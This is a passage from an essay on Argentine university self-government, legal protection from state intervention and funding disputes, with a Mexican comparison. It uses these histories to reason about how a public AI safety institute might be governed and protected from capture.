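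The change at Córdoba was real, even though Finocchiaro seems to be right about the order of events. Life seats disappeared there, and Finocchiaro grants that the petition's plan for a wider electorate went far beyond what Buenos Aires had won in 1906.

The reform changed how universities were governed far more than it changed what they did. Buenos Aires gained some distinguished research institutes, such as Bernardo Houssay's in physiology, but Buchbinder calls these exceptions in a university that went on mainly training lawyers, doctors and engineers. This is a reason to doubt that self-government will by itself produce good safety research.

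### The remedies

Before the reform, councillors chose their own successors, so they had little reason to listen to anyone outside the council. The reform gave the choice to an assembly with equal numbers of full professors, substitutes and students, so no group could fill a council alone. Under the Buenos Aires charter, if there were too many substitutes, they took turns in order of seniority, so the council could not invite only those who supported it.

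Fixed terms replaced the life seats. Councillors served three years, a third of them left each year, and nobody could return without sitting out a term. A single election therefore could not replace the whole council, which took three years. But councillors had to leave just as they were learning the job, which tends to give permanent officials more influence.

Both 1918 reforms at Córdoba came with a rule against patronage. Matienzo's charter barred councillors from any paid university job except teaching. They also had to wait two years after their term to take a post created while they served. The Buenos Aires charter had the same rule.

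Open competition for chairs was meant to stop appointments through connections. A jury would judge candidates in public on their record and teaching. In 1918 this was only a promise, and the Buenos Aires charter kept the lists of three. Under competition, connections can still influence the choice of jury. Godio complains that even today's rules give juries too much discretion and let them question candidates behind closed doors.

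Parallel courses let students avoid bad professors who already had chairs by taking a rival course instead of the official one. Substitute professors could offer these courses on any subject in the curriculum, as could graduates and recognised experts with the faculty's permission. The university had to set aside money each year for these courses and for research. Parallel courses are perhaps the cleverest of the remedies because they work even when nobody can remove the people in charge. Their weakness is that a captured faculty can refuse permission to outsiders.

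### An institute run by former developer staff

Imagine a public institute that tests AI models. A law forbids ministers, donors and developers to give it instructions. Its nine-member council appoints the director, approves the research programme and fills its own vacancies by majority vote. Six of the first nine members used to work for developers, which is reasonable because few other people know how a company trains its largest models. The other three are academics.

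When an academic retires, the six can replace them with another former developer employee. They can do this without conspiring, because people tend to trust candidates whose work they have seen, and for these six those are often former colleagues. If one of the six leaves, the remaining five still outvote the three academics and can choose a similar replacement. Once all three academics have left, the council may consist entirely of former employees of the companies it was set up to examine.

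An institute's own members could direct its research in a developer's favor without breaking the law or receiving an instruction from the developer. Some may own shares in a former employer or hope to go back, and others may have picked up its view of which questions are worth asking. They might approve every study of how to repair a fault in a model and none of whether the company knew about the fault before release.

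Former employees can be good candidates, since some leave a company because they object to what it is doing, and they may know exactly where to look for problems. The trouble comes from letting any group choose its own successors. A council of academics could drift the same way, and so could one drawn from AI safety groups, which are also insular.

Fixed terms alone would not help this institute, because the same majority would choose the new members. The patronage rule would do more if the institute extended it to developers, so that councillors had to sell any shares in them and could not work for one until two years after leaving the council. This would put off some knowledgeable people, so the institute might have to pay councillors well. The institute could also copy the parallel courses by reserving part of its budget for proposals the council had turned down and letting an outside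 panel choose among them.

### Who should vote

The most important change would be to let someone else elect the council. The institute's researchers have the best claim to a vote, because they understand the work and would suffer under a bad director. But they should not be the only voters. In June 1918, most voters in the electorate Matienzo had created still chose someone other than the candidate the students trusted to change things. Researchers whose contracts depend on the director may likewise vote to please the director.

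Students were useful voters at Córdoba because they suffered from bad teaching and, unlike professors, did not owe their jobs to the old councils. A safety institute would have few students, and its trainees might be hoping for jobs at a developer. The people harmed by its mistakes would mostly be outsiders, such as patients at a hospital that buys a model because the institute has called it reliable. They would be too numerous and scattered to organise an election, but the institute could choose some of them by lot.

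Graduates are a worse fit. Buchbinder notes in *Peronismo y reformismo* that they voted in university elections in some cases after the reform. A university's graduates go into all sorts of work, but many people who leave a safety institute would probably join AI developers, the main private employers in the field. Giving them a vote could let those companies regain influence over the institute.

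A reasonable electorate might have three equal parts, so that none could fill the council alone: the institute's own researchers, safety researchers elsewhere who take no money from developers, and members of the public drawn by lot. The lay voters would choose councillors without having to judge experiments, much as Argentine students voted for councillors without sitting on the councils. Deciding who counts as a safety researcher would be harder, since whoever keeps that list could tilt the election. The institute should use plain criteria that are easy to check, as the Buenos Aires charter did when it required students on longer courses to have completed three years before they could vote.

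### Party politics

A serious objection to self-government is that elections bring party politics into the university, and there is plenty of evidence for this in Argentina. Carreño describes a committee of the Radical Party that extended its political work into the University of Buenos Aires during Yrigoyen's first government. In 1931 the critic Gaviola, whom Godio quotes through Buchbinder, wrote that a professor whose vote was already committed lost academic judgement and became the servant of an electoral clique. Scotto, a former rector of Córdoba, adds in *El “mito” reformista y sus paradojas* that student organisations have often supported or even joined the cliques they were supposed to fight. She also complains that the large professional faculties use their numbers to impose their interests on the rest.

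A small institute could have the same problems. If it employed thirty researchers, sixteen votes would win their part of the election, and a candidate could collect many of them by promising chips to the largest team. The losers might spend the next year trying to undo the result instead of doing research.

But the unelected councils at Córdoba were political too. They considered political connections when drawing up lists of professors and, according to the early historians, sheltered an elite that had lost power nationally. The students knew this but had no vote to change it. Elections let the losers try again, which is a good reason to prefer them, provided the winners do not control too much. An elected council could set the budget and broad programme while outside juries chose the researchers. The council should not be able to alter findings, and no team should get extra seats because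 it is large.

The institute should also ignore the 1918 charters' requirement that elections be held by public vote. Argentina had made the ballot secret in national elections six years earlier. A junior researcher who votes openly against the director's candidate may need the director to renew their contract the following month.

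## Legal autonomy: what a statute can and cannot stop

The reformers of 1918 got their elected councils from a presidential decree, and a later president could take them away by the same means. How well a legal right protects a university depends largely on who can cancel it. A president can cancel a decree in an afternoon, but cancelling a statute takes a vote in Congress, which gives opponents time to object. To cancel a right in the Argentine constitution, two thirds of the members of Congress must declare that a reform is necessary, and a convention called for that purpose must then approve it. This last kind of protection, called entrenchment, puts a rule out of reach of ordinary legislation.

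Intervention is the government power most dangerous to a self-governing university. The government sends in an official who takes over the powers of the rector and councils, so the university can lose its other rights all at once. Cantini, in *La autonomía y la autarquía de las universidades nacionales*, calls intervention an extreme and temporary measure, since a permanent one would amount to abolishing autonomy. The jurist Vanossi, whom Cantini quotes, thought Argentine governments had turned this exception into a normal and almost permanent practice.

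### A century of university laws

The law of 1885 did not mention intervention. Cantini thinks that nobody at the time would have objected to a president taking over any part of the public administration. Presidents repeatedly took over universities while the law was in force.

In 1947, during Juan Perón's first presidency, Congress replaced it with Law 13,031, which set the same detailed rules for every national university. The president now appointed the rectors and, according to Campolieti's *Las oscilaciones de la autonomía universitaria*, the full professors as well. Law 14,297 of 1954 kept the presidential appointment of rectors. Both laws promised the universities autonomy in teaching and science. Neither mentioned intervention, but the president had little need for a special power to replace rectors he already appointed.

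The military government that overthrew Perón in 1955 reversed his university policy. It provisionally took over the universities, repealed both of his laws and told the universities to write their own charters. It did this by decree-law, a decree that a government issues in place of legislation when there is no Congress. Under a 1956 decree-law, each charter would take effect ten days after publication and prevail over any existing law or regulation that contradicted it. The decree-laws, which Congress ratified in 1958, did not mention intervention either, which Cantini finds strange in a regime so favourable to autonomy. The jurist Sanguinetti complained that no rule regulated interventions or even expressly authorised them, although they were frequent and usually abusive.

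Later laws did include rules on intervention:

| Law | Government | Who could intervene | Grounds | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17,245 (1967) | Military | President | Insoluble internal conflict; manifest failure to fulfil the university's purposes; grave disorder or subversion | A fixed term, then elections |
| 20,654 (1974) | Elected | President | Manifest breach of the law; grave disorder; insoluble internal conflict; subversion, or a serious conflict of powers with other public bodies | A fixed term |
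| 22,207 (1980) | Military | President | Manifest breach of the law; grave disorder; insoluble internal conflict; serious conflict with the powers of the state | A fixed term |
| 23,068 (1984) | Elected | President | Notorious breach of the law; imminent risk of disorder; insoluble internal conflict; serious conflict of powers with the state | The period set by the law |
| 24,521 (1995) | Elected | Congress, or the president during its recess, subject to its approval | Insoluble conflict that makes normal operation impossible; grave disorder; manifest breach of the law | Six months at most |

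Until 1995 these lists empowered presidents as much as they restrained them. None of the clauses required a judge to confirm that a ground existed. Three of the laws also counted a serious conflict with other state bodies as a ground, so a university could lose its authorities over a serious dispute with the government.

The 1984 law is the oddest of the five because a democratic Congress let the president intervene over a mere risk of disorder, while the dictatorship's 1980 law had required the disorder to be grave. Cantini attributes this to how the law was passed. In December 1983 the new elected government had used the 1980 law to intervene in every national university and restore the 1966 charters. Congress wanted to repeal the 1980 law but needed a legal basis for the interventions still under way, so it copied the clause with small changes. The 1984 law was supposed to return the universities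 to normal within eighteen months. In 1993 the Supreme Court held that it was still in force, because Congress had never passed the permanent law it had promised.

The Congreso de la Nación Argentina passed that law, the Higher Education Law, in 1995. Article 30 took the power to intervene in universities away from the president for most of the year and gave it to Congress. It also removed conflict with the government as a ground for intervention, and added that an intervention may never impair academic autonomy. Cantini considers Article 30 the strongest guarantee that Argentine universities had ever received. Under Article 31, police cannot enter a national university without a judge's written order or a request from its lawful authorities. The events of 1966 are the obvious background to this rule. A ministry that objects to a university's charter has ten days to go to a federal court,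 and otherwise the charter stands.

### The University of Buenos Aires in 1966

On 28 June 1966 the armed forces overthrew President Arturo Illia. General Juan Carlos Onganía became president, dissolved Congress, removed the Supreme Court judges and banned party politics. The governing council of the University of Buenos Aires was one of the few bodies to condemn the coup, according to *La Noche de los Bastones Largos* (Díaz de Guijarro, Fernández Prini and colleagues, 2006).

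A month later, on 29 July, Onganía issued Decree-Law 16,912, which put university authorities under the orders of the education ministry. They had 48 hours to accept or resign, according to Instituto Ravignani's *Conmemoración 60° de la Noche de los Bastones Largos* (2026). Elected rectors who accepted could stay in office as the ministry's delegates. In Buenos Aires, rector Hilario Fernández Long and the council refused. Students, teachers and graduates occupied five faculties in protest.

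Police cleared the buildings that night. At the science faculty they forced doors, broke windows and filled the classrooms and courtyard with tear gas. They beat and arrested the people inside, including the dean and members of the faculty's elected council. Argentines call it the Night of the Long Batons. The university had little hope of help from the Supreme Court, since Onganía had replaced its judges, and the new ones included the dean of the university's law faculty.

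In August, 77.4 per cent of the science faculty's teachers resigned. Díaz de Guijarro and colleagues put the total for the whole university at 1,378, and *El final de una etapa* (Díaz de Guijarro, 2008) repeats that figure. *Gobernar a la universidad*, a history from the national university accreditation agency, CONEAU, gives a lower count. It quotes a study by the Instituto Di Tella, a private research centre, in which 22.4 per cent of 5,647 teachers resigned, or about 1,265 people. The 5,647 must be teachers in the whole university, although CONEAU's text assigns them all to the science faculty, which had only about 1,500 students. The gap between the two totals might come from a misprint of 24.4 as 22.4, since 1,378 is 24.4 per cent of 5,647. On either count, the university lost more than a fifth of its teachers.

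Onganía's newly appointed rector did not accept the science professors' resignations until 22 September, and even then he did not accept the terms in which they had written them. *50º conmemoración de la “Noche de los Bastones Largos”* (Facultad de Psicología, UBA, 2016) lists the resolution.

The losses varied widely between subjects. Philosophy and Letters lost about 60 per cent of its teachers to resignations and later dismissals, and by March 1967 only 4 of its 28 sociology professors were left. The main history chairs hardly changed. At La Plata, a reform of the education course continued and may even have deepened. The government was especially suspicious of sociology and psychology, but opportunity probably mattered too, since several of those who resigned had contacts who could help them find work abroad, according to the Instituto Ravignani. Teachers had argued for weeks about whether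 to resign. Some wanted to stay and make the government take the political damage of dismissing them, much of which it avoided because so many resigned.

### What became of Clementina

The science faculty's Instituto de Cálculo did most of the university's research in computing and applied mathematics. It had the country's first university computer, an 18-metre-long British Ferranti Mercury that cost £152,099. Its users named it Clementina after a song it could play. *Un lugar para Clementina* (Jacovkis, 2011) describes how the staff used it from 1961 to model Andean rivers and Latin American economies, work on the orbit of Halley's comet and write the first Argentine programming language. In 1963 they helped to start a degree in computing, partly because technicians trained by a computer manufacturer knew only that company's machines and so remained tied to it.

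By 1965 the institute's director, Manuel Sadosky, was warning that its computer, Clementina, was out of date. Talks to buy a modern replacement were well advanced when the government intervened. According to Jacovkis in *The First Decade of Computer Science in Argentina*, the whole staff of about a hundred people then resigned, and the institute disappeared for more than twenty years. In some accounts, the new authorities also destroyed Clementina.

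Raúl Carnota corrects both stories in an article published alongside Jacovkis's. The dean whom the government installed praised the institute as a valuable initiative and reopened it under a new director in December 1966. Clementina ran for another four years, even though its technicians could no longer get essential spare parts. But the dean dropped the talks about replacing it and set up a committee, the first of several that came to nothing.

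Carnota found almost no research of value in the institute's reports from these years. The mathematical economics group, which had built models of whole economies, kept its name but became a programming service for the state savings bank. The institute did give useful programming help to scientists elsewhere in the faculty. IBM staff taught the degree's courses on languages and systems from the company's instruction booklets, so students now got much the kind of training the degree was meant to replace. Clementina stopped for good in 1970. Computing students then had to run their programs on the engineering faculty's machine, as Jacovkis and Wachenchauzer describe in *Evolución de la computación en FIUBA*.

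In 1968 the institute still had a director, a working computer and classes in progress, but the government had ended its research without abolishing anything. A statute that guaranteed the institute's existence would therefore have protected very little of what made it valuable.

### The record from 1930 to 1976

The 1966 takeover was one of many. Rodríguez (2014), in *La universidad argentina durante la última dictadura*, lists interventions in 1930, 1943, 1946, 1955, 1966 and 1976, and finds that each was meant to remove the rectors, professors and students who did not fit the regime in power. There was a military coup in each of those years except 1946.

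The intervention of 1976 was the most brutal. Within days of the coup, officers were running all 26 national universities, twelve under the army and seven each under the navy and the air force. Hundreds of people lost their posts, and many others were killed. Rodríguez gives a figure of 750 people disappeared at La Plata alone, which probably includes some whom paramilitary groups murdered before the coup. Mauricio López, rector of San Luis until 1976, disappeared the following year, and no clause about the appointment of rectors could have protected him.

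Rodríguez's list leaves out 1974, when an elected government did something similar. Perón had returned to power, and that year Congress passed the law that limited intervention to four grounds. *El 24 de marzo, la dictadura y la universidad* (Buchbinder, 2026) recounts that after Perón died in July, the government of his widow, Isabel Perón, replaced every rector except one. The new rector in Buenos Aires, Alberto Ottalagano, called himself a fascist. He closed the university for about a month, made every teaching post provisional and then reinstated teachers selectively.

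This makes it hard to blame interventions on the army alone. However, the rectors who lost their posts had not been elected, and the Peronists of 1974 were largely replacing their own appointees. Jacovkis and Wachenchauzer note that the governments of 1973 to 1976 never restored autonomy and filled university offices according to the balance of power between the extreme left and right of their own movement.

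### Why Congress cannot bind itself

Article 30 would have barred a president from carrying out most of these takeovers alone. But it is only part of a statute, and Cantini points out that all laws Congress passes have the same rank, so none can limit a later one.

Article 30 limits the takeover of a university to six months and three grounds, none of which is unwelcome research. But Article 30 is a statute, and a later statute prevails over an earlier one. If Congress passed a new law to take over a university for two years because it disliked the research there, Article 30 could not stop it. Neither could the promise never to impair academic autonomy, for the same reason.

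Cantini concludes that the time limit and the grounds have legal force only against the president, during the three months a year when Congress is in recess and the president may act in its place. This slightly understates the article's legal effect, because in the other nine months it gives the president no power to intervene at all. That restriction matters more than any list of grounds, since presidents ordered nearly all the interventions. It still leaves a gap, because the constitution lets presidents issue emergency decrees with the force of a statute.

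Sanguinetti had suggested requiring a special majority in Congress for any intervention. Cantini thought this excessive and doubted it was constitutional, even after the 1994 reform.

### What the constitution adds

A constitutional right outranks every statute, including later ones. A 1991 case showed that the universities needed this protection even under an elected government and a working court. The University of Buenos Aires had declared that the education ministry could not hear appeals against its final decisions, and the president had annulled the declaration by decree. Campolieti describes how the Supreme Court sided with the president. The judges held that the universities had only autarky, the power to run themselves under rules imposed from outside, and that "university autonomy" was a shared aspiration without a technical legal meaning.

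Three years later, Article 75(19) of the reformed constitution required Congress to pass education laws that guarantee the autonomy and autarky of the national universities. The 1995 law then moved appeals against a university's final decisions from the ministry to a federal court.

Molina (2014), in *La autonomía institucional y académica de las universidades nacionales*, reads the clause as a limit on Congress. On this reading, Congress may regulate universities but may not take away their power to organise and govern themselves, and the government may not use financial decrees to make their teaching or science depend on it. Molina reports that the courts were lukewarm at first but later struck down some articles of law. If this reading is right, a statute restoring presidential rectors would be invalid, however recent it was.

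The outcome is less clear for a law that took over one troubled university for two years. The constitution does not mention intervention, let alone limit it to six months. Campolieti believes the drafters avoided a clear definition of autonomy because they could not agree on one. A court would have to decide how much interference autonomy allows, and the universities might lose.

Argentina had already tried a constitutional promise of university autonomy, with poor results. The 1949 constitution referred to autonomy explicitly, but Cantini notes that it was in force when Congress passed the 1954 law, under which the president continued to appoint rectors. In 1956 a military government abolished that constitution by proclamation. Constitutional protection is worth having, but it depends on clear wording, judges who will apply it, and a government that accepts the constitution.

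### Was the law worthless?

A pessimist could say that the legal texts made no difference, because governments took over the universities whenever they wanted to. The charters of the 1950s prevailed over contrary laws, yet they were overridden in one night in 1966. Article 30 would not stop a general who has already dissolved Congress and removed the Supreme Court.

A statute cannot stop generals, but the record before 1995 is not a fair test of a strong guarantee, because no university law had given Congress alone the power to intervene. For decades the laws either ignored intervention or listed reasons for which the president could intervene. Many takeovers were outrageous but broke no university law.

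Rodríguez's list of twentieth-century interventions ends in 1976, and since 1983, under elected governments that respected the constitution, the universities have chosen their own authorities. But for the first twelve of those years the law gave them hardly any protection. It let the president intervene over an imminent risk of disorder and did not contain the word "autonomy", an omission that Cantini says caused no problems. In Pettit's terms the universities were still dominated, since they depended on the president's restraint. Later governments wrote that restraint into the constitution and then into the Higher Education Law.

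A constitutional government does not guarantee a good university law. Cantini found that elected and military governments alike had passed both laws that favoured autonomy and laws that reduced it to a minimum. Congress gave Perón, an elected president, the power to appoint every rector.

A statute can protect a rector only against a government that wants to remove them but still obeys the courts. Such governments are common, and they can do a great deal of damage if the law lets them. In the present funding dispute, the rectors who oppose the government are still in office. This is only weak evidence that the statute protects them, since nobody can tell whether the government would have removed them if it could.

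### A safety institute with its own statute

The same reasoning applies to a public AI safety institute that a legislature creates by ordinary statute. Suppose the institute reports that a model the defence ministry has just bought can be tricked into revealing secrets, and the minister wants to replace the director. If an earlier minister set up the institute without a statute, the minister can simply appoint a new director. The American government could repurpose its AI safety institute without a vote in Congress because no statute had created it. If a statute lets only the institute's council remove the director, the minister would have to persuade the legislature to change the law or win in court, and either would take time and draw attention to the report.

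The statute should state who may take over the institute, because the Argentine legal texts that didn't specify this left the president free to act. Conflict with the government should not be a ground for takeover, since a good safety institute will have many such conflicts. A judge should have to confirm that a ground exists before anyone takes over. Article 30 does not require this, although Argentine law already requires the police to get a judge's order before they enter a university.

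Time limits on an appointed director would be less useful for an AI safety institute than for a university. Six months is a small part of a student's degree, but a developer might release several models in that time, and the director could leave all of them untested.

None of this would protect the institute from the legislature that created it. A later majority could dismiss the council, rewrite the institute's purpose or close it. Argentina's dictatorship closed an entire university, at Luján, by statute in 1980, and the restored Congress had to pass another law in 1984 to give it back its legal existence and autonomy. Hardly any country would amend its constitution to protect one laboratory, so most safety institutes would have to accept this risk.

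A hostile government could appoint a compliant director instead of closing the institute. The best researchers would probably resign, as they did in Buenos Aires. The statute would still be in force, and the institute could keep running routine tests on ageing equipment and publishing the results under its old name.

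## Control of money: autonomy without an income

A government can let a university's budget shrink even if it cannot dismiss the rector. Funding has been the main dispute between the Argentine state and its national universities since Javier Milei became president in December 2023. The constitution guarantees the universities autarky, meaning control over their own finances, as well as autonomy, and the dispute has tested how much that guarantee protects them.

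### What autarky covers

Under autarky, a university is a legal person separate from the ministries and administers its own funds. A university that can administer a budget may still be unable to earn an income, and neither ability lets it force the state to fund it.

The universities have most of the power to spend. Under the Higher Education Law, as Argentina's Congress amended it in 2015, each one approves its own budget and keeps any money left at the end of the year, so it can save for equipment such as a microscope. The rector and councillors answer personally for how they manage the money, and the national audit office, which works for Congress, checks the accounts. Each university also sets its own pay scales, but it can only pay what the Treasury sends, and in practice the government negotiates salaries with the unions for the whole country.

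The power to earn is narrower. A university can sell goods and services, accept gifts and inheritances, and set up companies and foundations. But the law bars it from spending income from contributions on current expenses, such as salaries and electricity. A rich graduate can therefore pay for scholarships but probably can't cover salaries if the university runs short of money.

The universities have very little power to make the state pay. The law makes the national state responsible for funding them but sets no amount. The original 1995 text, reprinted in *Ley de Educacion Superior* (2023), required the state to contribute enough to guarantee the universities' normal functioning, their development and the fulfilment of their purposes. A judge could at least have asked whether a budget met that test. In 2015 Congress replaced this article with the current one, which bars the state from cutting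 its contribution because a university has other income. The current article gives the universities no sum to sue for when prices rise and the budget does not.

### The funding law of 2025

Between December 2023 and July 2025, prices in Argentina rose by 220.45 per cent and the pay of university staff by 128.49 per cent, according to the government's own figures in Boletín Oficial's *Decreto 759/2025* (2025). A salary therefore bought about 29 per cent less at the end of the period than at the beginning, and restoring its purchasing power would have taken a rise of 40.25 per cent. Salaries make up most of a university's spending, so total budgets probably fell by a roughly similar proportion in real terms, though the pay figures do not measure this directly.

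Congress had already passed one funding law, but Milei vetoed it, and in October 2024 the lower house failed to override the veto. On 21 August 2025 Congress passed another, Law 27,795, which ties the universities' money to the consumer price index. Boletín Oficial's *Ley de Financiamiento de la Educación Universitaria y Recomposición del Salario Docente* (2025) requires the government to restore the value that funding for running costs lost to inflation between May and December 2024, then adjust that funding every two months during 2025. Salaries must recover everything they have lost since December 2023 and keep pace with prices every month afterwards. Scholarships get a similar increase to make up for past inflation.

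The government estimated the cost for 2025 in its decree:

| Requirement | Cost in 2025 (billions of pesos, rounded) |
|---|---|
| Restoring the value of salaries | 618 |
| Moving allowances into basic pay | 179 |
| Scholarships | 149 |
| Running costs | 123 |
| Total | 1,070 |

Pay accounted for three quarters of the total. The government put the two pay items at about 2.5 trillion pesos for 2026, more than half of the universities' budget for that year.

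Milei vetoed the law on 10 September. The lower house overrode the veto by two thirds a week later, and the Senate did the same on 2 October. The constitution then required the president to promulgate the law, which he did on 20 October. But in the same decree he declared it suspended until Congress identified the money and put it in the national budget.

The decree relied on an older statute about carrying out the budget, which suspends any law that orders spending without expressly providing the funding until the budget includes that funding. Congress had written a funding clause into Law 27,795, which told the government to rearrange existing budget lines and allowed it to use any revenue above the forecast. The government objected that the clause gave no sums. The objection is reasonable, because universities can't rely on revenue above the forecast to pay salaries.

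However, the older rule is also only a statute, so if the two laws conflict, the later one should prevail. The government replies that they don't conflict, because Law 27,795 never repealed the older rule and is the kind of law that rule was written for. But this reading would let a president whose veto was overridden suspend almost any spending law by finding its funding clause too vague, so an override would have little effect.

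### Orders to pay

The rectors' council and the University of Buenos Aires went to court. In a resolution quoted in El Cronista's *La UBA va a la Justicia para que el Gobierno cumpla*, the university's governing council complained that the decree formally promulgated the law but suspended it in substance.

A federal judge, Martín Cormick, ordered the government to apply the articles on salaries and scholarships immediately, while the case continued. This temporary injunction did not cover running costs. An appeals court upheld it on 31 March 2026.

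The government then lost twice in the Supreme Court in June, as Agretti reports in *Universidades* (2026). It had asked the three judges to withdraw because they also taught at universities, and they refused. They unanimously rejected its appeal against the injunction on the procedural ground that the injunction was not a final judgment, without deciding whether the decree was constitutional.

Earlier that month the government and the unions had agreed on a pay rise of 24.3 per cent, most of it in June and the rest in October. The litigation may have helped produce this agreement. The rise was well below the 40.25 per cent that the government itself had calculated for July 2025, although salaries and prices had changed since then.

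On 6 October, Cormick decided the main case. He held that the part of the decree suspending the law was unconstitutional, according to iProfesional's *La Justicia declaró inconstitucional el decreto que frenó el financiamiento universitario* (2026). He also ordered "immediate compliance", as quoted in El Litoral's *La Justicia ordenó al Gobierno aplicar la Ley de Financiamiento Universitario* (2026). The government appealed.

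The government won a smaller point two weeks later, when the appeals court agreed to hear its challenge to Cormick's deadline, which gave it five days to comply with the injunction or face daily fines. According to La Brújula 24's *Financiamiento universitario: un fallo judicial favorece al Gobierno* (2026), the government argued that the injunction had expired and that it had complied anyway, since pay had risen faster than prices between December 2023 and August 2025. The claim about pay is very hard to reconcile with the decree, which shows pay far behind prices in July 2025, unless the government was counting rises it granted later. The court has not decided whether the government complied, and agreeing to hear the challenge did not automatically suspend Cormick's order.

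In November the prosecutor attached to the appeals court advised it to uphold Cormick's main ruling. Perfil's *La fiscalía dictaminó que el decreto del Gobierno que suspendió la Ley* (2026) also describes a report sent to the Senate around then, in which the government said it was obeying the law and the courts but gave no date for restoring salaries, scholarships or running costs. By 6 December the appeals court had not ruled, more than a year after Congress overrode the veto.

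### The 2027 budget

Congress has meanwhile tried to raise the universities' funding through the annual budget. The government proposed 7.3 trillion pesos for 2027, and in November the lower house raised this to 11 trillion, the amount the rectors had asked for. M24Digital's *El Senado frenó el Presupuesto 2027 por los fondos universitarios* (2026) reports a budget vote of 137 to 111, with three abstentions. The article on universities passed by 30 votes, according to Perfil's *Universidades* (2026).

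The Senate has not voted yet. Its budget committee postponed its report on 3 December and plans to sign it on 10 December, so that the full Senate can debate the bill on 17 December. La Prensa's *Presupuesto 2027* (2026) describes a compromise the government is considering, which would give the universities about 9 trillion pesos and reduce the payroll contributions they pay as employers, bringing the total close to 10 trillion. Milei intends to veto the article if the Senate keeps the 11 trillion.

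This vote also matters for the court case. The government says it suspended the funding law because the budget has no money for it, and that reason would be much weaker if Congress added the money to the budget.

The rectors have some bargaining power. Several parties that usually cooperate with the government say they will vote for the 11 trillion unless the universities accept less, and together with the Peronists they would have a majority. But a veto would hurt the universities far more than the president. Senator Carolina Losada, who says she would in principle support the lower house's bill, warned that the universities would be the ones to suffer from a veto (Goy, *Losada, sobre los fondos para 2027*, 2026).

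### The government's case

Milei mainly argues that a country with a long history of inflation has to stop spending money it does not have. According to the decree, the state would have to print money to pay for the law, and the resulting inflation would reduce the value of the salaries that Congress wanted to protect. The finance secretary, Carlos Guberman, told senators that the lower house had turned a planned surplus of 0.2 per cent of national output into a deficit of 0.6 per cent. The universities account for part of that change, because the deputies also gave more money to other bodies, including the national research council.

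The government also questions what it gets for the money. iProfesional's *El Gobierno defendió el presupuesto universitario y presentó cifras sobre graduación* (2026) reports that the education secretary, Carlos Torrendell, put the universities' share of national spending in 2027 at 3.88 per cent and showed deputies figures on costs, enrolment and graduation. A university's spending per graduate is high when most students drop out, and taxpayers are entitled to ask why so many do.

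Cost per graduate is a poor way to set a budget. It treats a student who leaves after three years of engineering as having learned nothing, and it charges the whole cost of research to the students who graduate. If the government paid by this measure, universities would have a reason to do less research and to pass weak students, since both would lower their cost per graduate.

Milei's government has also accused the universities of avoiding audits, and in 2024 it tried to send in auditors who report to the president. The universities can't reasonably object to an audit as such, and the funding law they are trying to enforce requires one. They have good reason to prefer the audit office that reports to Congress, because the president is the other party in a dispute over their money.

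The rectors' case rests more on who gets to decide the spending than on economics. Congress sets the budget, and two thirds of each house voted for this spending after hearing the president's objections. The government has a serious argument about the right level of spending, but the universities have a much better one about the decree. The prosecutor called the decree a "second veto", which the constitution does not provide for.

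### Is a general cut direction?

A government can direct research by controlling its funding, but the suspension of the university funding law does not mention any research topic. The government also suspended laws on disability and children's health care. *La suspensión de leyes mediante decretos del Poder Ejecutivo* (2025) notes that in all three cases Congress overrode the president's veto, and he then promulgated and suspended the law with the same arguments he had used for the veto. The other two suspensions are unlikely to have been meant to influence university research, so saving money is a much more likely motive.

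A general cut can still change what gets studied. When pay falls by 29 per cent, a computer scientist can move to a private company more easily than a medieval historian can. An experiment that needs imported chemicals will stop before a project that needs only a library. The university may end up with less work in some subjects. This is a serious loss, but it does not amount to directing research, because nobody used the cut to bring it about.

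Autonomy still has some value when funding is cut, because it lets the university decide where to save. The minister can reduce the total budget but cannot order the rector to close the sociology department, and an elected council can protect work that the government dislikes. That freedom shrinks with the budget, because a council that spends nearly everything on salaries has few choices other than dismissing people.

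The government could use the cut to steer the universities when it starts to restore their funding. The budget has separate lines for the universities' running costs, hospitals, science and technology, and outreach. A government could restore the hospitals' money, which voters notice, and leave the science line frozen. It could also settle first with rectors who keep quiet. The reported offers for 2027 concern only totals and payroll contributions. But a rector waiting to learn whether next year's budget will be 9 trillion or 11 trillion has a reason to avoid annoying the president, even if the president has asked for nothing.

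The universities depend on the president's willingness to pay, much as people in Pettit's example depend on a doorkeeper, and part of their funding is already being withheld. So far the courts have not been a strong enough check on the president.

### Mexico's single payment

Mexico once tried to end this kind of dependence by giving its national university a final payment. The National University in Mexico City had gained partial autonomy in 1929, but it still had to choose its rector from three candidates named by the president of the republic, and the state still paid it an annual subsidy.

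In September 1933 a congress of Mexican universities resolved that higher education should follow a socialist philosophy. The philosopher Antonio Caso argued that a university should not have an official creed. Vicente Lombardo Toledano, who directed the national university's preparatory school, defended the resolution. The quarrel led to a strike, and the rector resigned.

The government responded in October with a new law, which the education minister, Narciso Bassols, took to Congress. The law gave the university almost complete control of its own affairs. The university's council could elect the rector without a list from the president. The law also removed the word "National" from the university's name. It replaced the annual subsidy with a single fund of ten million pesos, and once the government had paid that, it would owe the university nothing more.

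The fund was much too small to work as an endowment. At 5 per cent interest, ten million pesos would have earned half a million a year, which was not enough to run the university. The new rector, Manuel Gómez Morín, a lawyer who had helped to set up the central bank, cut spending severely during his one year in office. Many professors taught for little or no pay.

Independence left the university poor, but it also helped the university keep its freedom of teaching when Mexico amended its constitution in 1934 to make state education socialist. That freedom would have been harder to keep if the university had still belonged to the state.

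The university could not manage for long without federal money. Gómez Morín's successor, Fernando Ocaranza, sought money from President Lázaro Cárdenas's government in 1935, failed to reach an agreement and resigned. The next rector, Luis Chico Goerne, was on much better terms with Cárdenas, and federal funding resumed.

The law of 1933 was still in force, so the government did not have to pay any of this. That arguably left the university more dependent than it had been in 1929, because a government has to explain itself when it stops a subsidy required by law, but not when it stops a voluntary one.

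A new law ended the experiment in January 1945. It made the university national again, as a public body with the right to govern itself, and gave a board of fifteen people the power to choose the rector. It also listed an annual federal subsidy among the university's resources, but left the government to set the amount in each year's budget. This returned the university to roughly the position Argentina's universities are in now, with a recognised claim to public money but no fixed sum.

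### When the payer can wait

A government can lose every important ruling and still get much of what it wanted, because delay hurts the universities more than the government. In Argentina, the government keeps the money while the case continues, but lecturers still have to pay rent. Some of them will have found other jobs before the final judgment, and back pay won't necessarily bring them back. Inflation also reduces the real value of what the government owes, unless the court adjusts the debt for it.

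The universities have kept their independence in other respects. Their elected rectors are still in office, have sued the government repeatedly and have persuaded the lower house to overrule it on the budget. In October they joined another national march. Autonomy has let them oppose the cuts in ways that a ministry department facing the same cuts could not have, but it has not restored their purchasing power.

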